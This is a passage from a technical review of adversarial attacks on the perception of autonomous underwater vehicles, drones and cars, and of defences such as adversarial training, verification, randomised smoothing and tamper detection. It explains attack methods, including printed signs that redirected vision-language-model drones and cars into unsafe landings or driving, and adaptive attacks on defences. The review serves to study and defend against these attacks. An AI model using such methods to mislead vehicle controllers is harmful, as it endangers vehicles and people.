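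$$o_t^{\text{adv}} = o_t + \delta_t, \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t^{\text{adv}}), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

At time $t$, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_t$ to the true observation $o_t$. The controller $\pi$ chooses its action $a_t$ from this false observation, but the vehicle's next state $s_{t+1}$ depends on its true state $s_t$ and that action, so the attacker changes the vehicle's course only through the controller's actions. In this study, the attacker has no access to the controller's internals and learns from recordings of the task being done safely, but must be able to change observations as they arrive.

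On a docking AUV, these observations are positions and speeds, not images. Chang and colleagues expect a real vehicle to locate the dock using a printed marker on the dock's front. An attacker with only physical access would therefore have to cause errors in the marker reader or the navigation instruments, and could not set each number in the observation separately.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, tested a stronger attack of this kind on a simulated robot car. The car's controller gives a probability to every combination of speed and steering angle and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Most earlier attacks tried to change one sampled action, but the controller might then choose a similar action that works almost as well. The new attack shifts the whole distribution by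 maximising

$$J = -\ln \int \sqrt{\pi(a \mid s^*)\,\pi(a \mid s)}\; da ,$$

where $s$ is the true observation and $s^*$ the perturbed one. $J$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The attacker has full knowledge of the controller and uses projected gradient descent, with a limit of 0.1 on the change to each number. The table gives the average reward in three navigation tasks.

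| Task | No attack | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 26.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Drive in a circle | 42.1 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Press buttons | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

The new attack reduced the reward by 23%, 21% and 41%. The abstract's figure of 22% measures how much larger these reductions were than those of the best earlier attack, averaged over ordinary and hardened controllers. For ordinary controllers, the average advantage was 19%, and most of it came from the button task. In the other two tasks, the reduction was only 5% to 7% larger.

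A lower reward shows that the robot did its task worse, but not where it went. It may have driven slowly, wandered or hit something. The tables also don't include results for random noise of the same size, so they don't show how much of the drop in reward depended on computing the perturbation rather than adding noise at random.

### The smallest noise that leads to a collision

A group of researchers in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a network can do, looked for the smallest errors that could lead a vehicle into an unsafe state. They measured each sequence of false observations by its largest error,

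$$\Delta = \max_i \|\delta_i\| ,$$

and searched for the sequence with the lowest $\Delta$.

The search builds a tree of possible paths. Each branch is a command the controller can give, such as a left or right turn. For each command, a verification program finds the least observation noise that would make the controller give it. The search always extends the path that has needed the least noise so far, so the first path it finds between a safe state and an unsafe one needs the least noise of any such path. For aircraft, the researchers started at a collision and worked backwards.

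They applied this to a neural network based on a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. The lowest noise that led to a collision was 0.63% of each input's range. When only the other aircraft's bearing could be wrong, the error had to reach about 5 degrees to cause a collision. Most of the dangerous paths needed false observations at more than three-quarters of the steps, and a single false observation did not lead to an unsafe state in any of the four systems tested. This supports the conclusion from the drift example that persistence matters more than one large error.

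In the search, the least noise that caused a failure on a simulated cart that balances a pole was 1.6%. An attack that used its own trained network first succeeded at 1.65%, but two simpler attacks needed more than 13%. Testing with only the two simpler attacks would have greatly overestimated the controller's robustness.

The guarantee would be harder to obtain for an AUV. The method requires a short list of possible commands and a simulator that predicts the result of each, but an AUV's fins can move to any angle and currents vary. The researchers took the false observations designed for a formation-flying controller and tested them on a version with continuous commands. The aircraft came closer together but never collided.

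### Vehicles that steer by camera

How image perturbations affect a vehicle's path is clearest when a network converts the image directly into a steering command. In *Adversarial Driving*, Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) attacked such a network with full knowledge of it, in two simulators and on a small wheeled robot. The network's steering output ranges from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The table gives the average change in this output in one simulator when each pixel could change by at most 1, apparently one grey level out of 255.

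| Perturbation | Average change in steering |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.002 |
| One pattern for all images | 0.111 |
| New perturbation for each image | 0.478 |

With a new perturbation for each image, the simulated car left the road within seconds. A single pattern applied to every image had a weaker effect, but it made sharp bends difficult because it kept pushing the steering to the same side. Strengthening the pattern hardly increased its effect. At 8 grey levels, the average change in steering was only 0.128 because the pattern pushed the steering one way on some images and the other way on others.

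This design is unusually easy to attack because it steers the wheels directly from the image, without the map, state estimator or position measurement that most AUVs would use in between. The attacker also had digital access to the camera images. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao et al., 2022) tested printed perturbations, which require only physical access, on a real robot with a learned controller.

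Filtering does not always stop an attack. In *Learning Image Attacks toward Vision Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris attacked simulated drones and cars that follow a target by keeping its detection box in the centre of the camera image. Malicious software on the vehicle suppressed the real box and created a false one elsewhere. If the false box stays to the right of the centre, even a correctly working controller keeps turning the vehicle right, because turning never brings the box to the centre.

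In one test, a car followed another car using boxes smoothed by a Kalman filter. A run scored 100 if the cars collided; otherwise, its score reflected the distance between them. The average was 1.5 in 10 normal runs and 70.9 in 10 runs with the attack, which is consistent with about seven collisions. Yoon and colleagues also cite an earlier attack that did not necessarily need to alter more images when the target used a Kalman filter. An attacker who moves the box gradually can stay close to the filter's predictions. However, the car test compared the attack with unaltered images rather than with random noise, and the perturbations could change pixels by 10 or 20 grey levels, more than the usual limit of 8.

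### Signs that redirect a drone

The closest evidence of an attacker redirecting a vehicle with physical access alone comes from printed signs. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked drones and cars that use vision-language models to make decisions. In the main drone test, the model had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing, and the attacker put a sign on the unsafe one. The signs used readable text such as "Safe to land" rather than hidden noise.

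The attacker does not need to know the model's weights, but must know its instructions and be able to test signs on it in advance. The method collects promising phrases, then searches for the combination of phrase and colours that works best across many views. Against GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, the signs succeeded on 73% of the images used in the search and 71% of new ones. Without a sign, the model never chose the unsafe roof.

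Those tests used still images. In a flight simulator, where the drone's view changed as it flew, the drone landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with the sign and in none without it. The sign steered the drone by the definition above, because it changed where the drone landed. The change came from a single choice between two roofs, so it resembles a planner's false alarm more than a slow drift.

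Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car while another car was in its way. GPT-4o told the robot to drive on in 88% to 93% of cases with a sign and 4% without one. For the open model InternVL, the rates were 42% to 54% with a sign and 17% without. These are rates of commands given in response to the photographs, not of collisions.

The wording mattered more than the appearance. In the landing test with GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 6% for poorly chosen words in optimised colours. On another model, a conventional patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded in only 10% of cases, and one covering 64% succeeded in only 40%.

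In the robot test, GPT-4o recognised the obstacle, mentioned the risk of a collision and read the sign correctly, but then followed the sign because it mistakenly treated text in the scene as an instruction. The study shows that a misled model can redirect a vehicle, but gives little evidence about whether faint perturbations could do the same. Such signs could affect an AUV only if it had a model that could read them, and in most water the vehicle would have to be close to the sign.

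### Tests on underwater vehicles

No published study appears to have computed a perturbation against an AUV's sensors and then measured the vehicle's path, in simulation, in a tank or at sea. Researchers have attacked stored sonar images and, separately, have trained AUV controllers in simulators.

The Penn simulator already has a sonar, a neural network, a controller and a moving vehicle, which is most of what a first test would need. Researchers could compute a perturbation that makes the pipeline always seem too far away, then repeat the same run with random noise of equal size. They would report the vehicle's distance from the pipeline after 10 minutes. Given the results with cars, an attacker with digital access and full knowledge of the network could plausibly cause a lasting change in the vehicle's path, although the Penn network's apparent robustness might prevent it.

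An attacker with only physical access has to keep up the error while the vehicle moves. If an AUV travels at 1.5 metres per second and its forward-looking sonar has a range of 50 metres, an object straight ahead stays in view for about 33 seconds. A 2-degree heading error over that time moves the vehicle less than 2 metres sideways. To push it further off course, the attacker would have to place many objects along the route, travel with the vehicle, or trigger a decision, such as a detour, that lasts after the object is out of view.

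## Training and certifying more robust models

Filters and position fixes limit how far a perception error can push a vehicle off course. Developers can also try to prevent the error by training the network on perturbed examples, which can make it much harder to mislead but does not guarantee robustness. They can try to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter the network's output, but so far such proofs work only for small networks or very small perturbations.

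### The two loops of adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as a contest between an attacker and a trainer. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, a study of radar classifiers, use the same formula:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner loop carries out the attack by holding the network's weights $\theta$ fixed and searching for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the loss on a training image. The outer loop is ordinary training on the perturbed image, adjusting the weights to lower the loss. The old perturbation may not work against the new weights, so the inner loop has to search again.

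Adversarial training takes much more computation than standard training. Wickramasinghe and colleagues use ten steps of projected gradient descent in the inner loop, so each update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Ten steps also find only an approximate maximum of the loss. If the inner attack is weak, the network may learn to resist little besides that attack.

The linear ship detector from the start of this reference illustrates the effect of the training. The worst perturbation lowers a ship's score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With 250,000 weights of size 0.001, that sum is 250, so an attack with $\epsilon = 2/255$ lowers the score by 1.96 points. Suppose training leaves nonzero weights on only the 10,000 most reliable pixels, each of size 0.005. The sum falls to 50, and the same attack lowers the score by 0.39 points. But the detector no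 longer uses information from the other 240,000 pixels, so it may make more mistakes on unaltered images.

### Gains and costs on ordinary photographs

Researchers have the best measurements of robustness for classifiers of ordinary photographs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests these classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models on this leaderboard with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model for each image set.

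| Images and budget | Robust model, unaltered images | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

An ordinary classifier usually scores close to 0% under such attacks, so the gain is large. All three robust models use a 2024 method called MeanSparse, and the leaderboard had no newer model when Bunzel compared them.

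Some of the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models on unaltered images comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared models of the same design, the average gap was 8.5 percentage points for ImageNet. For CIFAR-100 it was still about 14 to 17 points, depending on how closely the designs had to match.

The robust model is less accurate on ordinary images and helps only during an attack. Using the figures in the ImageNet row, if attacks always defeat the ordinary model, the robust model gets more images right overall only when more than about 16% of them are under attack. A military user might accept the lower accuracy even if attacks were much rarer, because an attacker can choose the moment when an error does most harm.

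### Radar classifiers

Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained three networks on radar images with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and attacked them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The images came from MSTAR and from five classes of FUSAR-Ship, a set of ship images.

| Network | MSTAR, unaltered | MSTAR, under attack | Ships, unaltered | Ships, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% | 54.5% | 42.4% |
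| AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% | 45.0% | 39.0% |
| Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% | 52.1% | 41.8% |

The small losses in accuracy on ships are less encouraging than they look, because the networks' accuracy was already low. They were trained on only 500 images, and some classes were much more common than others. The study gives no results for the same networks without adversarial training, so it doesn't show how much of the weak performance on ships came from the defence.

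Robust networks often need to be larger, which is a problem on a satellite or drone. Wickramasinghe and colleagues removed parts of each network one at a time, choosing those that used the most computing resources and mattered least to its output. They repeated the attack after each removal and stopped once accuracy on attacked images had fallen by more than 5% of its starting value. After brief retraining and a switch to less precise numbers, AlexNet was 18 times smaller and still classified 73.1% of attacked MSTAR images correctly. Robustness therefore doesn't require a large onboard computer, at least for these simple images.

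The attack was a fairly weak test because it started from the original image each time, with no random restarts, and was the same kind of attack the networks had trained on. Wickramasinghe and colleagues did not test simulated reflectors, and Peng and colleagues had found that training on pixel perturbations hardly helps against those.

### Object detectors

A detector can fail by missing an object, misplacing its bounding box, giving it the wrong class or reporting something that isn't there. Training against one of these failures may not prevent another. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) tested this on everyday photographs, with funding from the European Defence Fund.

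They started with YOLOv3, the detector that TNO attacked, and retrained copies of it on images altered by different attacks. OSFD changes pixels by up to 7 grey levels to distort the features inside the network, which causes errors of all kinds. EBAD makes the detector misclassify objects. Its strongest version changes pixels by up to 50 levels, which anyone would notice. The table gives mean average precision (mAP).

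| Images used for retraining | Unaltered | Under OSFD | Under strong EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| OSFD | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Strong EBAD | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Three-quarters OSFD, one-quarter strong EBAD | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The mixture gave nearly the best protection against both attacks and lowered the score on unaltered images by only 0.03. Protection transferred less well between the attacks in Faster R-CNN, another common detector, which scored only 0.34 under OSFD after training on strong EBAD.

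These numbers probably overstate the protection. Winter and colleagues tested the retrained detectors on the same attacks as before and apparently did not compute new ones against them. This would explain why the copy trained on strong EBAD scored 0.69 on unaltered images but 0.70 on images altered by a weaker version of EBAD. An attack computed against that copy should have lowered its score. The training images also seem to come from a single round of attacks on the original detector, so the inner loop ran once instead of being repeated as the weights changed.

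Both the benchmark and studies of patches show that protection depends on the attack used in training. In *AdROD* (2026), which concerns road vehicles, a detector trained on patches targeting people resisted attacks on stop signs noticeably worse than one trained on patches targeting stop signs. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes patches that mislead detectors that rely on paired visible and infrared images from drones. Adversarial training reduced the patches' success rate from 78.4% to 52.1%.

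OSFD perturbations computed on YOLOv3 reduced that detector's mAP by 91%, but reduced the mAP of DINO, a newer detector built on transformers, by only 27%. This is good evidence that the perturbations transfer poorly to DINO. It is weak evidence that DINO's design can resist an attacker who knows it without special training, because Winter and colleagues never computed an attack on DINO itself. Attacks designed for transformers now exist, including those in *Corrupting Attention* (2026) and *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*.

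### Retraining a sonar detector on its own failures

Aubard and colleagues brought adversarial training to side-scan sonar in *ROSAR*. An AUV recorded the walls of Leixões harbour in Portugal, and a small version of the YOLOX detector had to find them. That detector had learned to imitate a larger one, so that it could run on board. The researchers tested it on three new sets of images:

- 148 images from the same mission as the training data, with 248 labelled boxes
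- 98 images taken at the surface in windy weather, with 153 boxes
- 551 images taken in a storm, with 800 boxes and many black lines where the sonar had left the water

They then defined two kinds of change that the detector ought to tolerate. The first is overall noise, which may alter every pixel by a share $\epsilon$ of its own brightness:

$$(1-\epsilon)\,x_i \;\le\; x_i' \;\le\; (1+\epsilon)\,x_i .$$

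With a 1% limit, a pixel with a grey value of 200 can change by up to 2 levels and a black pixel not at all, so this noise cannot brighten a deep shadow. Aubard and colleagues call the noise random, but it is computed using projected gradient descent.

The other change imitates dropped sonar lines. It may darken the pixels in randomly chosen rows to as little as a share $\epsilon$ of their original brightness, and it leaves all other rows alone:

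$$\epsilon\,x_i \;\le\; x_i' \;\le\; x_i .$$

A lower $\epsilon$ therefore allows darker lines. In both cases, the detector fails if its objectness score for a box drops below the threshold or it assigns the box a different class.

The software finds the point of failure by repeatedly halving a range. For overall noise, the range starts at 0% to 8%, and the first attack uses 4%. If the attack succeeds within two minutes, the search continues between 0% and 4%; if not, between 4% and 8%. After five rounds, the remaining range is 0.25 percentage points wide. The software saved every image that fooled the detector, 1,017 with overall noise and 1,462 with dark lines. The researchers retrained one copy of the detector on each set and repeated the search.

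| Change the detector tolerated | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Overall noise, mean | 1.07% | 1.57% |
| Overall noise, median | 0.73% | 1.37% |
| Darkening of lines, mean | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Darkening of lines, median | 4.6% | 6.4% |

The mean tolerance for overall noise rose by almost half, from $\epsilon = 0.0107$ to 0.0157. For a pixel with a value of 200, that is from about 2 grey levels to 3. The improvement of "up to 1.85%" given in the abstract matches the median for dark lines, in percentage points.

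Even the retrained detector tolerated only a fraction of the darkening that a storm can cause. Real dropped lines are completely black, while the search darkened lines by at most 40%. The comparison isn't exact, because the attack could set the darkness of each pixel in a line to do the most harm, while storm damage isn't targeted.

Aubard and colleagues count the detector as safe if the attack finds no failure in two minutes, so a longer or better attack could lower all of these figures. On the other hand, they attacked only the highest-confidence candidate box, and another candidate might still have marked the same wall.

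The mean may also have risen partly because the search tests only boxes that the detector initially finds, and the retrained detector found fewer. For example, if a detector finds 200 objects, half with a tolerance of 1.6% and half with 0.5%, the mean is 1.05%. If it stops finding 70 of the weaker ones, the mean over the rest rises to 1.35%, although no object has become harder to hide. Comparing only the objects that both detectors find would remove this effect.

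### What the retrained sonar detector missed

Aubard and colleagues also ran the detectors on images without any computed perturbation. The table shows results after 15 epochs, or passes through the retraining images.

| Test images | Retrained on | Objects found | False alarms | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mission | No retraining | 82% | 76 | 0.64 |
| Same mission | Overall noise | 54% | 15 | 0.68 |
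| Same mission | Dark lines | 53% | 24 | 0.64 |
| Surface | No retraining | 59% | 28 | 0.60 |
| Surface | Overall noise | 37% | 0 | 0.68 |
| Surface | Dark lines | 36% | 0 | 0.67 |
| Storm | No retraining | 74% | 143 | 0.69 |
| Storm | Overall noise | 53% | 32 | 0.71 |
| Storm | Dark lines | 56% | 46 | 0.70 |

The researchers interpreted the drop in false alarms as a sign of less overfitting and more reliable detections. A box from the retrained detector is more likely to be right. But on the same-mission images, retraining on overall noise prevented 61 false alarms while increasing the number of missed objects by 69, from about 45 to about 114.

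That trade is slightly bad even if a miss and a false alarm are equally serious. In a search for mines, a false alarm may require a second pass, while a missed mine can sink a ship. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the weighted total of errors rises from 526 to 1,155, more than double. A detector that finds only half of the mines when attacked does little to protect ships, even if it finds that half reliably.

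The loss may be partly due to the choice of confidence threshold. Average precision combines results over a range of thresholds, and it normally can't exceed the share of objects the detector finds at the lowest one. The retrained detector scored 0.68 but found 54% of the objects, which suggests that it finds more at a lower threshold. Aubard and colleagues could have set both detectors to find 82% of the objects and then compared false alarms. If the retrained detector still raised fewer, it would be better for finding mines too.

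The amount of retraining also mattered. After 20 epochs instead of 15, the copy retrained on dark lines found 74% of the same-mission objects with 46 false alarms, a much smaller loss of performance. A third copy, retrained on 151 images with adversarial patches, found only 39% after 15 epochs. Patches computed for a different detector covered the labelled objects in those images, so this copy may have learned to rely less on the objects' appearance.

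There was also no control copy of the model retrained for equally long on ordinary sonar images. This matters because retraining on unaltered images can itself greatly improve performance under attack. When Winter and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 on unaltered photographs, its mAP under a mild version of EBAD rose from 0.22 to 0.49 because the new photographs resembled the test set.

### Proving that no perturbation works

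An attack can show that a network is unsafe but never that it is safe. Verification tries to prove that every allowed input gives an acceptable output:

$$\forall x':\; P_{\text{in}}(x') \Rightarrow P_{\text{out}}\big(f(x')\big).$$

For an image classifier, $P_{\text{in}}$ holds for all images within the perturbation budget, and $P_{\text{out}}$ holds if the correct class has the highest score.

Nobody can test all those images one by one, so a verifier works with ranges. It starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel may take, then calculates the lowest and highest value each part of the network could produce. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for any other, the proof is complete.

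These ranges soon become too wide. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere from −1 to 1. Their difference is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only their separate ranges must allow for any difference from −2 to 2. Over many layers the excess width accumulates, and the verifier can no longer determine whether a real perturbation could change the answer.

The verifier can narrow the ranges by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU neuron is simple to analyse once it is known to be on or known to be off. But if 50 neurons could be in either state, there may be $2^{50}$ combinations, or about a million billion. Good verifiers discard most of them early, although verification is NP-complete and no known method is fast in every case.

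All this is harder for a full detector, which has a large input and produces many candidate boxes that later software filters to remove overlaps. For each object, the verifier must show that some correct box always survives. The Penn team that studied pipeline following avoided this by verifying a small classifier one image tile at a time, but some tiles remained undetermined. Aubard and colleagues used alpha-beta-CROWN, one of the strongest verifiers, but only for the quick attack it runs before attempting a proof. They judged a complete proof infeasible for YOLOX with the computing power they had. *LipSSD* (2026) describes certified defences for object detection as being at an early stage.

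Certificates for detectors exist under narrower assumptions. ObjectSeeker runs a detector on copies of an image with different parts masked, so that some copies should leave out a patch meant to hide an object. Its guarantee requires the patch to be confined to a limited area. In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues instead covered the whole scene with an adversarial texture. In simulation, this reduced the share of people that a detector found by 43 percentage points without ObjectSeeker and by 35 with it. The result doesn't contradict the certificate, which doesn't cover a texture of that size, but the label "certifiably robust" might mislead users who don't know about that limit.

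### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without analysing the inside of the network. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer:

$$h(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+z)=c\big), \qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $z$ changes each pixel independently and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that no perturbation with an L2 length below

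$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the result. Here $\Phi(u)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $u$ standard deviations, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses that calculation.

To see where the formula comes from, picture the noisy copies as a cloud of points around the image. An attacker who moves the image by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud with it. The network may divide up the space in any way, but the move does most harm if all copies classified as $A$ lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to it. If a share $p_A$ of the cloud lies on that side, its centre is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the boundary. Moving the cloud towards the boundary reduces the share to

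$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the same worst case, the runner-up's share grows to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$, which equals answer $A$'s share when $r = R$. For any smaller $r$, $A$ stays ahead however the network works internally.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, half the range from black to white, and the network gives the same answer for 90% of the noisy copies and a single other answer for the remaining 10%. The inverse normal values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

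$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28+1.28) \approx 0.64 .$$

A change of 8/255 to every pixel of a 500-by-500 image has a length of

$$\sqrt{250{,}000}\times\frac{8}{255} \approx 15.7 ,$$

about 24 times the certified radius. The certificate would cover a change of 8 grey levels to about 400 pixels, roughly a 20-by-20 square. Spread evenly over the whole image, it would cover only a third of a grey level per pixel. A perturbation outside the radius may still fail, but the formula no longer rules it out.

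More noise enlarges the radius only if the network can still recognise the object. Certifying a radius of 15.7 with the same probabilities would require a $\sigma$ of about 12, or twelve times the whole brightness range, which would destroy the image.

More confidence doesn't close the gap either, because the software has to estimate the probabilities from a sample. If the model classifies all of 100,000 noisy copies the same way, the software can establish with 99.9% certainty that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the certified radius is then only about 1.9. At a millisecond per copy, classifying one image would also take 100 seconds.

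The certified radius doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the length of a faint change to every pixel grows with the square root of that number. Randomised smoothing is therefore more useful for very small images. On a 32-by-32 colour photograph, a change of 8/255 to every value has a length of only 1.7. For a large sonar or camera image, the certificate covers changes that are extremely faint or limited to a small area, but not the usual change of 8/255 to every value.

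### Smoothing with generated radar views

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces random noise, which doesn't produce realistic radar images, with a generative model that redraws the vehicle as it might appear to the radar from other directions. The classifier then votes on the redrawn images. The idea is that the vehicle's main features survive redrawing, while a fine perturbation probably doesn't.

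They tested it on MSTAR images. The table shows accuracy, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

| Attack | No defence | Random noise, σ = 0.002 | Random noise, σ = 0.02 | Ten generated views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 99.5% | 20.0% | 94.7% |
| Repeated gradient steps, budget 0.001 | 44.0% | 59.6% | 20.4% | 95.5% |
| Repeated gradient steps, budget 0.005 | 0% | 0% | 20.6% | 94.2% |
| Three simulated reflectors on the vehicle | 30.5% | 27.6% | 16.2% | 85.6% |

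With a single generated view, accuracy on unaltered images was 85.1%, lower than with no defence, so voting accounted for much of the defence's performance. The result for reflectors is the most interesting because adversarial training on pixel changes gave little protection against them.

The pixel attacks were extremely weak, though. Their budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 grey levels, a sixth of the limit that Wickramasinghe and colleagues used, so the 94.2% here doesn't show an improvement over their 75% to 84%.

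The comparison with random noise is also unfair in two ways. At $\sigma = 0.02$, or about 5 grey levels, accuracy on unaltered images was only 20%, which suggests that the classifier had never trained on noisy images. Developers who use randomised smoothing normally train the classifier on such images. At $\sigma = 0.002$, the noise was far too faint to help. With vote shares of 90% and 10%, the certified radius would be 0.0026. A change of 0.005 to every pixel of a 128-by-128 image has a length of 0.64, about 250 times that radius.

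The table reports that noise of half a grey level raised accuracy on unaltered images from 90.0% to 99.5%, which is hard to believe because so little noise should hardly affect an ordinary classifier. The two figures may come from different classifiers or images. Most of the published percentages also fit a test on 550 images rather than the stated 500, and those for the undefended classifier under attack appear to leave out the 55 images it misclassified before the attack.

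Generated views also lack the certificate that makes randomised smoothing appealing. The proof above relies on the noise being normally distributed, and nobody has derived a similar radius for this generator. In principle, a change to the original image could make the generator redraw a tank as a truck from every direction.

### Attacks adapted to a defence

Brignac and colleagues tested perturbations designed to fool only the classifier, and they leave attacks that account for their defence to future work. Their results therefore show only that redrawing disrupts attacks not designed to survive it.

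A simple defence for the linear ship detector shows how misleading such a test can be. Before scoring an image, the software rounds each pixel to the nearest of 16 brightness levels, which are 17 grey levels apart. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so almost every slope is zero. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow, so the attack fails completely and the detector appears perfectly robust.

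The rounding blocks the attacker's calculation but does not make the detector any harder to fool. An attacker who knows about the rounding ignores it when deciding whether to raise or lower each pixel, and raises pixels with positive weights by 2 grey levels and lowers the others by 2, as before. Most pixels still round to the same value, but about 2 in 17 round to the neighbouring value, which is 17 levels away, so the average change is still 2 levels. The score again changes by about 1.96, and the detector misses the ship.

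Black-box attacks can expose this problem because they don't need slopes, which is one reason why AutoAttack includes one. But a standard set of attacks cannot anticipate every defence. With a random defence, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, just as the designer of a printed patch averages over many views. Against generated radar views, he would look for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_t\Big[L\big(f(G(x+\delta,\,t)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

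where $G$ is the generator and $t$ the viewing direction. This would take a lot of computing, because the gradient has to pass back through every step of the generator. He could start with a cheaper approximation and see whether it worked.

Winter and colleagues tested a published attack on DETR, a transformer detector, that changed pixels by up to 30 grey levels and reduced mAP from 0.80 to 0.13. When they resized the altered images to their original dimensions, mAP recovered to 0.67, and they reasonably concluded that the perturbation was fragile. This does not show that resizing would protect DETR, because an attacker can account for the resizing when computing the perturbation.

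The corresponding test for the retrained YOLOv3 would be to recompute the OSFD and EBAD attacks with full knowledge of the new weights and see how much of the 0.69 and 0.65 remained. Aubard and colleagues did attack their retrained sonar detectors directly, which makes their modest gains more believable than some much larger ones.

A real enemy may not know which defence a navy's vehicles use, so fewer attacks will probably succeed in practice, and a defence that stops only uninformed attackers may still be worth having if it reduces accuracy only slightly. But AUVs and drones get lost or captured with their software aboard, and their owner may not learn that someone has studied it. Accuracy measured against an informed attacker remains usable for planning even after such a loss.

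## Detecting attacks with other sensors, input checks and people

Attackers can still fool a hardened detector, so designers also want to detect attacks as they happen. Software can examine an image for signs of tampering or compare it with data from another sensor. Designers can also protect the data on its way from the sensor to the network, which makes digital attacks much harder but does nothing against a painted pattern.

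### Traces of a computed pattern

Van Lier and colleagues suggested looking for the extra high frequencies that a fine perturbation adds to an image. A program can do this by comparing the image's high-frequency content with the usual level for that camera.

File size is a cruder measure of the same thing. Lossless compression predicts each pixel from its neighbours and stores only the error. If a perturbation brightens or darkens every pixel by a fixed amount with no obvious pattern, recording the direction takes up to one extra bit per pixel, or about 31 kilobytes for a grey image of 250,000 pixels. A change from calm to choppy water could alter the file size by more than this, so the check works best on successive images of the same scene. It is probably weaker on sonar and radar images, where speckle already varies sharply between neighbouring pixels.

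In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, Bouhlal and Brust of the German Aerospace Center combined several such measurements, including frequency content, file size, texture and the difference between an image and its JPEG copy, which grows with the amount of fine detail. They did this on a small computer suitable for drones, which also ran a network that marked ships in satellite images. For each type of alteration, they trained a separate classifier to distinguish altered images from clean ones, then tested it on about 3,000 of each.

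| Alteration | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, budget 0.02 | 2,994 | 14 |
| Projected gradient descent, budget 0.1 | 3,000 | 7 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 2,999 | 6 |
| Moderate blur | 2,996 | 3 |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the budgets are about 5 and 25 grey levels. The larger one is three times the usual limit of 8, so it should be fairly easy to detect.

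The classifiers trained to detect noise and blur did as well as those trained to detect attacks. The measurements therefore separate changed images from unchanged ones, but the study doesn't show whether a classifier could tell an attack from a dirty lens, or how well a classifier trained on one attack would detect another. If the clean images had already been JPEG-compressed, as public satellite images often are, the classifiers may also have learned to recognise traces of compression that images straight from a camera would lack.

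Other signals were less useful. Statistics from the ship network's output and running times caught 94% of the projected-gradient images but also flagged 25% of the clean ones. Readings of the computer's temperature, power and processor load did no better than chance. Bouhlal and Brust suggest that background processes masked any effect. Earlier studies they cite disagree. One reported up to 99% detection from memory behaviour, while another found no reliable pattern in processor counters.

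Bouhlal and Brust propose the method for real-time use but don't report how much delay it adds. In the experiment, the software waited a few seconds after each image for the hardware log to finish. The image measurements don't need that log and are probably much faster.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce frequent alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 14 of 3,000 clean images has a false-alarm rate of 0.47%, or about 17 false alarms an hour at one image per second. Software could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but consecutive images look alike and may trigger the same mistake.

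### Attacks designed to pass the check

Bouhlal and Brust did not test an attacker who knew about their check. Such an attacker could add the check to his calculation:

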